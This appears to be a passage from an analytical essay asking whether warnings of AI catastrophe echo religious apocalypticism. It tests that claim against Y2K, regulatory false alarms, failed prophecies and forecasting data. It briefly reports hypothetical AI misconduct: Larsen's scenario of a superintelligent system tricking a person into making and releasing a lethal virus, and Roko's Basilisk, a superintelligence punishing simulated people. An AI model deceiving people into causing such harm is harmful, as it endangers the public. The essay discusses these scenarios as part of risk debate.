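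Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of the programme, and a congressional committee's 2007 report on nanotechnology discussed the Singularity. But legislators could have wanted better materials and medicines without caring about immortality, and Geraci's examples don't show whether immortality mattered to them. Singularity University is a better example of these ideas attracting support, because it taught from Kurzweil's own books. It opened at a NASA research park with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, though some may have wanted the courses on finance and entrepreneurship.

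### Japan and the objection about race

If Christian culture shapes Western forecasts about robots, a country with other traditions should produce different ones. Geraci tests this with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in rocks, rivers and manufactured objects, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a Buddha. He meant that everything has it, and he has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci finds that people in Japan welcome robots as companions but don't expect them to bring an escape from the body or a final age.

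This contrast is suggestive, but Geraci compares different kinds of evidence. His American evidence consists of books that predict the far future, while much of his Japanese evidence is about ceremonies and attitudes to existing machines. He would need Japanese forecasts of superhuman AI to see whether they lack the apocalyptic features. He admitted that the Japanese evidence was tentative and that he knew nothing about India. He later wrote a book comparing India with the United States.

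Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies race and information technology, published a critique of the framework in 2019. He objects to Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns" because "our" makes the concerns of white, Western Christians sound universal. He also thinks Geraci's history has a large gap, because it mentions neither Joachim of Fiore nor any candidate for the Antichrist. Medieval Christians often imagined the enemy at the end of the world as a Muslim, and Joachim, a twelfth-century monk whose scheme of three ages influenced much of the later thinking about progress, identified Saladin as an Antichrist.

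Ali's criticism of the selection is fair, and Geraci, in *Religion among Robots*, later wrote that the study of religion itself arose as a tool of empire. But Ali also suggests that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy for keeping white people dominant as others challenge that dominance. He supports this with the history and with the observation that most people in these circles are white, Western men. He calls race a contributing factor, not the sole cause. Even so, the make-up of a group cannot show why its members believe what they do, and most engineers who dismiss the danger are probably white, Western men too. Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, extends the argument to AI as a whole and recommends opposing AI.

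### A conference and an internet forum

Ethnographers spend time among the people they study, so they can observe habits that those people don't write about. The anthropologist Beth Singler did this with two groups interested in the far future of technology, and described her findings in terms of "existential hope" and "existential despair". Hope is the belief that technology can remake human minds and bodies so that people become happier and more rational. Despair is the expectation that machines will dominate people and make their lives bad. She thinks anxiety about the present underlies both.

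Singler's example of hope was a two-day conference organised by a student philosophical society at an old British university in March 2016. The audience of up to 60 was mostly young, white and male, and many were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, said there was a strong ethical duty to eliminate unpleasant experience in all sentient beings, and proposed altering people to be happier from birth. E also told the young academics that writing journal articles was not enough. Speakers described the Earth as disposable and said humanity's future was among the stars.

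Singler suggested to a discussion group that the society's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about God, and the others strongly denied it. She still thinks they drew on religious language, perhaps without knowing it. That may be true, but if she would have taken agreement as confirmation and takes denial as a sign that the influence is unconscious, the conversation could not have provided evidence against her reading.

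She also recorded a small forecasting success. During the conference, the computer program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and one speaker was pleased to have won a bet about when this would happen. His hopes for the posthuman future evidently did not stop him from predicting the timing correctly.

Her example of despair was LessWrong, a forum about human rationality that Yudkowsky founded. She read it without taking part. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views, but only about 30 per cent came from families without any. Most members had therefore probably grown up with some religion at home. This makes a religious inheritance plausible, but it doesn't show that the inheritance affected anyone's estimates.

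Singler concentrates on an episode from 2010, when a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, wanting to exist as soon as possible for everyone's benefit, would have a reason to punish people who had known about it and not helped to build it. It might simulate them and torment the copies for ever. By this reasoning, anyone who read the argument was at risk, so members named the idea Roko's Basilisk after the monster that kills with a look. Yudkowsky banned the topic, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members compared it to what they had heard about sin in Sunday school, or to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

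The Basilisk episode shows that professed rationalists could frighten each other with an idea much like hell, but it is poor evidence about their forum's ordinary forecasts. Singler chose an unusually dramatic case, the founder suppressed the idea instead of preaching it, and the Basilisk is a different claim from the warning that a badly designed AI might kill everyone. She also did not study a comparison group, such as a forum for nuclear engineers or epidemiologists, whose members may also frighten each other. She says that asking only whether apocalyptic predictions succeed would miss the moral and social criticism in them. That is a reasonable choice for an anthropologist, but it means that her fieldwork gives no reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

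### Accusations against prophets of doom

Critics outside the universities have been less careful about this. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski called the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0" in a 2016 talk that people still circulate, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*. He said its believers expect to build their God, and that they face urgent demands in a cause that requires money.

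Cegłowski justified the comparison with a story in which visitors in robes come to the door and explain that a UFO is on its way. After an hour their arguments seem irrefutable. A listener who takes the "inside view" considers only the arguments and should join the visitors. A listener who takes the "outside view" notices the robes, the remote compound and the chanting, and concludes that this is a cult. The outside view suits people who cannot check the arguments for themselves, but Cegłowski also tried to check them. He argued that a brilliant mind may still fail to get a cat into a carrier, and that nobody could test claims about superintelligence with the technology of the time. The second objection is much weaker now that researchers have capable AI systems to experiment on.

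*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, uses Geraci's comparison to argue that climate change should take priority over AI, because AI forecasts resemble evangelical ones and climate forecasts do not. The student is responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for climate change. The student is 95 per cent confident of the resemblance, but uncertain how much it should lower confidence in AI forecasts. The argument depends mostly on track records. Ten of 17 old climate models matched the observed rate of warming, while AI researchers repeatedly promised too much. A poor record is a good reason to doubt a forecast, whether or not it sounds religious. But the student's examples of broken AI promises end in the early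 1990s, and AI has since done much of what those researchers hoped for.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, goes further and infers from the resemblance that warnings about AI deserve less attention from policymakers. Thelot fits these warnings to a six-stage story: a spoiled world, a prophecy, tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. To fill all six stages, Thelot has to combine the hopes of AI's promoters with the fears of its critics. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect a superintelligence to cause extinction, do not see this as a necessary step to paradise, and want its development stopped.

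Another problem with the template is that it also fits dangers people can estimate from physical evidence. Thelot's own secular example of a rescue is scientists working out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid, and people can estimate the danger of asteroid strikes from craters. Experience can also produce such fears without scripture. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the widespread fear after 1918 that another war would end civilisation came from the industrial killing people had just seen.

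Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book have discussed both its associations and its argument. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* connects Yudkowsky's fiction with an activist known as Ziz, whose "extremist rationalist cult" is accused of several murders, then calls the book's argument urgent but poorly developed. Only the criticism of the argument bears on whether the book is right. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book leaves premises unexamined and defines intelligence in a way that assumes its conclusion. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also addresses the premises. The journalist Sigal Samuel treats both the case for doom and the opposing view that AI is a normal technology as worldviews. She advises readers to examine the parts of each, because a coherent story can hide a faulty assumption.

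### How the accused reply

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they do not mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as hyperbole. They answer the charge of false prophecy by saying that people have often ignored real dangers, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. In his review of the book, Shariatmadari (2025) points out that many predictions of disaster have also failed, including one of Yudkowsky's own about nanotechnology, but adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

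The book's tone is partly tactical. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. More moderate campaigners think a careful tone works better with officials and academics. If two groups that both fear AI choose different tones for tactical reasons, tone is weaker evidence of religious thinking than critics assume. MIRI also does not speak for everyone who worries about AI, and Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that many researchers in the field reject its worldview.

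Critics also say that nobody could prove these forecasts wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares give too little evidence, though the three critics founded an AI company and so have an interest in the answer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute holds that scientific claims must be open to refutation or they come to resemble religious ones. *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, a September 2026 report by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, also gives the other side. In it, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a superintelligent system tricking a person into making and releasing a lethal virus, and points out that scientists already ask AI assistants which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies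 that making and spreading such a virus would be extremely difficult. Larsen and Xing disagree about laboratory work, which people can investigate without deciding whether anyone is religious.

Some of the forecasts also have dates. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead or enslaved, or upend their lives through related wars or weapons. A year without disaster would be evidence against this forecast, but only weak evidence. Suppose a reader at first thinks a 20 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk equally plausible. That outcome has a probability of 0.80 under the first estimate and 0.99 under the second, so the reader's confidence in the higher estimate falls from 50 per cent to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.99), or about 45 per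 cent.

Moynihan, who works on existential risk, acknowledges the theological echoes. But according to the undergraduate essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that transhumanism cannot be a religion because so many transhumanists have scientific or philosophical expertise. This defence is weak because experts can hold religious beliefs.

### Promises of a golden age

AI's promoters often face the same accusation. In Vox in 2023, the political theorist Elke Schwarz warned that people can justify terrible acts for the sake of something they hold sacred. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes a literal case of AI religion. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer of self-driving cars, registered a church with the American tax authorities to worship a "Godhead" made from AI. He said he had no better word for something a billion times smarter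 than the smartest human.

Most promoters make no such declaration, so critics have to interpret what they say. In an August 2026 essay published by the Social Science Research Council, the scholar of religion Suzanne van Geuns examined three of them. In his 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen repeats "we believe" like a creed and expects an "intelligence takeoff". Altman announces an "intelligence age" to follow the agrarian and industrial ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI will only take humanity more quickly to where it was already going. He expects democracy and the rule of law to win "if not inevitably, then at least statistically", but like Musk he does not state the odds.

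The philosopher Emile Torres calls such beliefs a "secular religion" that gives atheists the meaning they lost when they gave up traditional religion. Van Geuns thinks the label should prompt further inquiry. She asks why a story of humanity moving upwards attracts people, and she applies the question to Torres, who had an evangelical childhood, joined the New Atheist movement, then shared the hopes of the AI promoters and finally became their "ardent apostate". This is fair, but it also shows how easily the method can be applied to the people who use it. Torres's criticisms could still be right whatever led Torres to them, and the same is true of Andreessen's forecasts, despite his creed.

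### Hidden motives and a better test

Critics have explained the same forecasts in several ways. Geraci finds in them an ancient hope of salvation, and Ali finds a threatened racial order. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing an "anti-human worldview", and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames a story that the AI industry has imposed. All of these explanations could be partly true. But each critic fitted an explanation to existing texts, and the texts alone give little help in choosing between them.

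An organization's practices can help rule out some explanations for its warnings. MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings, and Truthdig attributes this to a belief that superintelligence will soon kill everyone. People who give up part of their pensions probably mean what they say, so MIRI's warnings are less likely to be marketing, though this reasoning doesn't extend to companies that sell AI. MIRI's sincerity also doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is.

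A more basic problem is how the books are selected. Suppose 300 books forecast the future of AI, and 30 of them contain all three of Geraci's features. A scholar who chooses four famous examples from those 30 will find the pattern in all four, although only one book in ten has it. A random sample of 50 would contain about five books with the pattern. Even a rate of one in ten would mean little unless the pattern is rarer in ordinary risk analysis, such as reports on dam safety, flood defences or pandemic planning.

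Researchers could therefore draw random samples of AI forecasts and ordinary risk reports, remove the authors' names and as many clues to the subject as possible, and give the texts to readers who do not know what the study is about. The readers would look for signs on a list fixed in advance. It should include signs of millennialism, such as a chosen group or a final perfect state, and signs of a grounded estimate, such as a stated probability or a description of evidence that would change the author's mind. If the list included only signs of millennialism, the readers could not record how careful a text was.

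At least two people should read each text, and the researchers should correct the readers' rate of agreement for chance. If each reader calls half the texts apocalyptic at random, they will agree on about half of them. Agreement on 80 per cent is then (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 60 per cent of the possible improvement on chance. If the figure were close to zero, the label "apocalyptic" would depend more on the reader than on the text.

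Such a study would measure style. To find out whether a millennial outlook affects estimates, researchers could follow the same authors for several years and record how they respond when the evidence changes. Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence and now wants to prevent it. He may have kept an apocalyptic outlook and changed the outcome he expected, or he may have changed his mind because of an argument. Notes made at the time, by someone who did not know what he would conclude, could have helped researchers tell which of these happened.

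## What happened after past warnings and promises

Close reading can show that a forecast resembles prophecy, but judging whether it was right requires looking at what happened afterwards. Even then, the outcome can be hard to interpret. The Year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, was a real technical fault that preachers linked to the Book of Revelation. Repairs cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and few serious problems followed. People still disagree about whether the warning was justified.

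### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s usually stored years as two digits, writing 98 for 1998, because computer memory was expensive. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the price of memory for one large machine of the early 1960s at about a dollar per byte, roughly the space for one character. By the late 1990s, a dollar bought a million bytes. Many programmers also assumed their work would be out of use long before the century ended.

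A program that stored years as two digits calculated a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, it would give 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000, and might then refuse a payment or stop running. Engineers could rewrite every date with four digits, or keep two digits and choose a pivot year, such as 30, so that the computer read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The second fix was quicker, but the fault would return when the calendar reached the pivot year.

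The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that a plausible claim about old mainframe programs was soon extended to personal computers, lifts, faxes and vehicles. The most frightening forecasts depended on chips built into equipment, because fixing a faulty chip would mean replacing the equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. According to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), tests in late 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, or 10 chips in a million rather than 20,000 to 30,000.

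By then many American evangelicals had been preparing for disaster for a year. *Y2K fervor finds home among evangelicals* (Cimino, 1998) described even mainstream evangelicals preparing for the end times. Religion News Service's *Christian conservatives reconsider Y2K disaster warnings* (1999) reports that the broadcaster James Dobson gave each of his 1,300 employees an extra $500 to get ready. The preacher Jerry Falwell called the Y2K bug "God's instrument to shake this nation". Other advisers told families to store food, water and weapons. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, expected the bug to destroy modern society and allow something simpler and better to replace it, which is millennialism in Hughes's sense.

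In *Confronting the Failed Failure*, Cowan (2003) separates evangelicals who prepared for Y2K computer problems from those who also saw them as fulfilling prophecy. Some of the most outspoken people softened their warnings before 2000. Michael Hyatt, whose Y2K books sold very well, had written that it was "downright impossible" for the disruption to be less than major. By October 1999 he called himself "a Y2K agnostic", though his website still sold a year's food for four people at $3,395. Another author, Shaunti Feldhahn, said she was less worried because repairs had gone well. Her explanation suggests a response to evidence, though the historian Richard Landes thought people were backing down because others accused them of spreading panic.

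Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K repairs cost. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, put the total at $200 billion worldwide, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). Other worldwide estimates were $320 billion and $500 billion.

Hundreds of computers went wrong after midnight, and engineers fixed most of them quickly. Some American health-insurance payments arrived late, a few credit-card companies billed customers twice, and Hong Kong's futures exchange had an outage. In Australia and New Zealand, the most serious reported problem Quiggin found was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

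### Whether the repairs prevented a disaster

Quiggin, who was a sceptic before January 2000, thinks most of the money spent on preparing for Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only a fifth of Italians thought the problem serious. A British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the New Year, but the warning proved unnecessary. Many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries had not prepared either, and they reopened in January with few problems.

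Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers had to handle the new date early. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would happen in 1999, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. He overstates what a count of zero can prove. If the expected number for 1999 had been three, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and the forecast for 2000 would then have been five or six failures, which would not have ended civilisation.

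The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, although it admitted some surprise at how well other countries did. It suggested that those countries had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from the countries that started early. Multinational companies had fixed their foreign offices, and some organisations switched to manual operation over the New Year. Bruce McConnell of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had helped to set up, said that without the work the bug would have significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world.

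Quiggin replies that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, Italians could not have relied on inspections of devices elsewhere, and that if relying on other countries did work, Australia should have tried it too. His reply works well against the claims about devices but is weaker for software. A company that repairs a widely used program repairs it for Italian customers as well, so Italy did receive some repairs. And if every country had waited for the others, there would have been no repairs to rely on.

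A quiet outcome is weak evidence about whether a warning was justified when people made repairs. The invented figures below give the chance of a quiet New Year in four situations.

| | If the danger was real | If the danger was slight |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough repairs | 95% | 99% |
| No repairs | 20% | 99% |

Someone who thought the danger was as likely to be real as not should lower that chance from 50 to only 49 per cent after seeing a quiet New Year in a fully repaired country, but to about 17 per cent after seeing one in a country without repairs. Most people only noticed the quiet where they lived, so they could mistake a successful warning for a false alarm, or the reverse. Feldhahn, for example, gave people like herself much of the credit for the urgency of the repairs.

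Quiggin thinks officials understood this. Someone who recommended waiting for faults and fixing them as they appeared would get little thanks for saving money, but would take the blame, and perhaps face a lawsuit, if anything broke. Recommending that everything be repaired was safe, because people would credit the repairs if nothing happened. Company boards had the same fear of blame, which weakens Congressman Stephen Horn's argument, reported in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), that they would never have allowed such spending if it had been unnecessary.

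The two sides are closer than they sound, since Quiggin also wanted vigorous repair of critical systems. The evidence supports that policy better than it supports the claims that the problem was a hoax or that the world narrowly escaped collapse. It only partly supports Hughes's belief that the outcome was a success for millennial feeling. Quiggin says few policymakers took North and similar writers seriously. But those writers let advocates of complete repair see themselves as the sensible centre and dismiss sceptics as extremists on the other side. Koskinen, a government official, himself said that "the world as we knew it would end" if work had stopped in early 1998.

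### Counting false alarms

One case cannot show how often warnings are wrong. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases in which someone had accused governments of regulating a health or environmental danger that was not real. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk was absent.

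Only four of the 88 cases passed: an American vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on treating food with radiation, and a plan to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner report that about a third of the cases were real risks and that scientists had not settled another third. One of the real risks was acid rain, which critics had called harmless to American forests. A federal assessment in 1996 found damage to spruce and fir at high altitudes.

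Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt but rejected the count. He complained that Hansen and colleagues had called risks real on weak grounds, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact. Doing so could hide false alarms. If all of the roughly 29 undecided cases also proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 33, or from 5 to 38 per cent of the 88.

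The definition also excludes alarms that governments ignored. In 1998 a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be connected with autism, but large studies later found no link. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm because no government withdrew the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but the warning is an obvious false alarm for anyone asking how often warnings prove wrong. It also did harm, because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

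Critics of regulation had picked the 88 cases as examples of overreaction, so the cases aren't a representative sample of all warnings either. If the classification is roughly right, the critics often chose poor examples, but we can't infer from this how likely the next warning is to be false.

The swine flu case shows how reasonable people can raise a false alarm without any religious influence. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968, while another theory was that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Experts thought the first theory supported an epidemic in 1977, although the next year in the sequence is 1979. President Gerald Ford asked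 for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because more vaccinated than unvaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. Officials had known of a British experiment in which six volunteers received the virus and four had only minor symptoms. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this.

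Even so, the decision to prepare was defensible. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the $135 million campaign could have prevented a similar loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of an epidemic was above 135/3,900, or about 3.5 per cent. At a true risk of 10 per cent, nine in ten such campaigns would prove unnecessary, but the policy would still save money on average. A false alarm therefore doesn't always mean the estimate was bad. The better criticism is that officials vaccinated 40 million people instead of storing the vaccine, which would have kept much of the benefit without exposing them to side effects.

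### A famine that failed to come and a pandemic that did

Some warnings fail outright. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed millions of people that decade, rather than the hundreds of millions he predicted. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and farmers have fed most of it with better seeds, more fertiliser and more irrigation.

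Ehrlich's defenders cannot easily credit his warning with preventing the famines. He had written that they would come in spite of any crash programme, and India had begun importing high-yielding wheat seed two years before his book appeared. Ehrlich made the fatalist error on Hughes's list. He could calculate population growth, but he was much too sure that nobody could grow enough food. To his credit, he gave a number and a decade, so readers could find out that he was wrong.

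Officials have also made the opposite mistake of reassuring the public too much. In January 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the public that the immediate risk from a new coronavirus was low. The World Health Organization later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. The January statement may have been true then, when few Americans had the virus. But people needed to know the risk over the next year, and they could easily take a calm statement about the present as a forecast.

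### Whether forecasters put salvation within their own lifetimes

Kevin Kelly, the technology writer whom Hughes cited, proposed in 2007 that most favourable predictions about future technology are expected to come true just within the predictor's own lifetime. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the pattern among people hoping to escape death by uploading their minds. Vinge fits it, since he was 48 when he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and would have been 78 at the deadline. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, though he expects medicine to keep him alive.

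Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of AI in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong explained in *AI timeline predictions* that he sometimes had to interpret phrases such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a final date. Sotala then compared the predicted dates with the predictors' lifespans, assuming that everyone would live to 80. Of the 65 predictions he could compare, only about half put human-level AI within the predictor's lifetime.

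Even if a large majority of predictions had fallen within the predictors' lifetimes, that would not have confirmed the law. If everyone said "twenty years from now", anyone under 60 would be naming a date within an 80-year life, even with no thought of personal salvation. A better test is whether older people name nearer dates. If the law were right, a 35-year-old might say forty years and a 70-year-old ten. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time in these data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. Age therefore accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI.

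Kelly's conjecture may still be right about the people he was describing, who hoped the technology would save them. The 95 predictions also came from people without that hope, so researchers would have to separate the two groups to test the conjecture fairly.

Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters favored dates 15 to 25 years ahead, which are near enough to interest people but far enough away to spare the forecaster embarrassment. They also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and they agreed with her. Writers who still cite the finding as evidence that AI experts have no special knowledge of timing are relying on that mistake.

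By the end of 2026, Vinge's forecast looks late but not foolish. He expected superhuman intelligence to be possible by 2023, and it did not arrive by then, though he also wrote that he would be surprised if it came after 2030. AI can now help solve problems that had defeated human experts for generations, but the human era has not ended, and people still run laboratories, companies and governments. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, have not yet arrived. The first looks much more plausible than it did when he made it, and AI has progressed faster than participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected. Anyone who dismissed these forecasts because they sounded like the Rapture would have been badly wrong about the technology. There is no comparable evidence for the promised escape from death.

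### *When Prophecy Fails*

Many people assume that believers in a predicted catastrophe become more convinced when it does not happen. The usual source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, the group had made little effort to recruit anyone beforehand. When nothing happened, Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and its members eagerly began spreading the news. Festinger used this as a leading example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. People can reduce this discomfort by persuading others to share the belief.

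In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had recently become available in Festinger's archive. The notes show that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and members pressed visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the chosen.

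The researchers had also intervened in the group. Its members took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message about the world being saved only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Another observer pretended to receive messages from space. The group soon broke up, and Martin did not defend the prophecy in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

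Given Kelly's evidence, we can't use the book as an example of a failed prophecy leading believers to recruit. But he slightly overstates his case when he says that belief simply collapsed. He accepts that members defended the prophecy for several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Martin later said that she had not really expected a physical rescue, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Both seem to have been saving what they could of the belief, which is roughly what Festinger's theory would predict. The theory is also supported by laboratory evidence, which an archive about one group cannot overturn.

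Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly on recruitment. Jehovah's Witnesses won fewer converts after failed dates, and a Baha'i group that had predicted a catastrophe lost members and enthusiasm. Scholars who believed that such movements usually survive had often studied groups that had survived. Kelly examined an influential list of five groups said to have survived and found that two had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody could verify the fate of a fourth.

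### Records that only survivors can keep

This bias is extreme for human extinction, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50 per cent chance of extinction per century, about 31 would still have inhabitants after five centuries. With a 1 per cent chance, about 951 out of another 1,000 would. Historians on every surviving planet in both groups would find that their own species had never gone extinct.

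If both groups of planets exist, a historian who doesn't know which one she lives in should still bet on the safe group, since about 97 per cent of the survivors are there. The case is harder if all planets share the same risk and nobody knows what it is. Some historians will then find a clean record whether the risk is high or low, so some philosophers conclude that the record is no evidence either way. Others reply that a person is more likely to exist if more planets survive, so the record is still evidence of a low risk. Until philosophers settle this dispute, "it has never happened before" is a weaker argument about extinction than about floods or bank failures.

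Evidence that does not depend on human survival avoids much of the problem. Astronomers can count craters on the Moon, and physicists have used the survival of other bodies in space to argue that particle colliders are safe. Smaller catastrophes also leave survivors to record them.

The selection effect does not excuse every failed forecast, however. The famine Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive, and a worldwide computer failure would have left plenty of witnesses. The fact that neither happened therefore counts fully against those forecasts.

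### Choosing what to compare a forecast with

To judge a new warning by past ones, people have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they think resemble it. That choice can settle the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. For example, a sceptic might compare a warning that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe with 100 dated prophecies of the end of the world, none of which came true. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that the estimate is never exactly zero. Under this rule, the chance that the AI warning is right would be (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1 per cent.

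A supporter of the warning might prefer to use Hansen and colleagues' 88 alleged false alarms, since most concerned technologies, chemicals or medicines. About 29 were real risks, which gives an estimate of (29 + 1)/(88 + 2), or 33 per cent. Both people's arithmetic is correct, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty.

Neither class is a good match. Most of the prophets had no laboratory evidence, and anyone alive to check a prediction that everyone would die will find that it failed. In the 88 cases, Hansen and colleagues counted a risk as real if it did some harm, such as damaging mountain forests, even if the harm fell far short of a global catastrophe.

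A closer match would be the very few technologies that many of their own developers feared might kill a large part of humanity. With three past cases and no catastrophe, the rule gives 20 per cent, and a single catastrophe among the three would double that to 40 per cent. The cases in a narrow class are more relevant, but the resulting estimate is very unstable.

Averaging the classes helps less than it seems to, because the result depends heavily on the weights. Weighting the prophecies and the alleged false alarms equally gives about 17 per cent, while giving the prophecies nine times the weight of the false alarms gives about 4 per cent. The forecaster still has to defend the weights, and can only do so by discussing how the technology might cause harm and what could stop it.

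## Experiments on judging the probability and size of a catastrophe

Forecasters who cannot agree on a reference class have to rely on judgement, and psychologists have spent decades measuring the errors people make when they do. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) collected their findings for people who estimate catastrophic risks. Hughes, in the same book, inferred biases from the history of religion and politics, whereas Yudkowsky relied on experiments in which researchers could compare people's answers with known facts or the rules of probability. But almost none of those experiments were about catastrophes. Yudkowsky noted that nobody had yet built up an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, and he recommended that somebody do so.

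### Dangers people can remember

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

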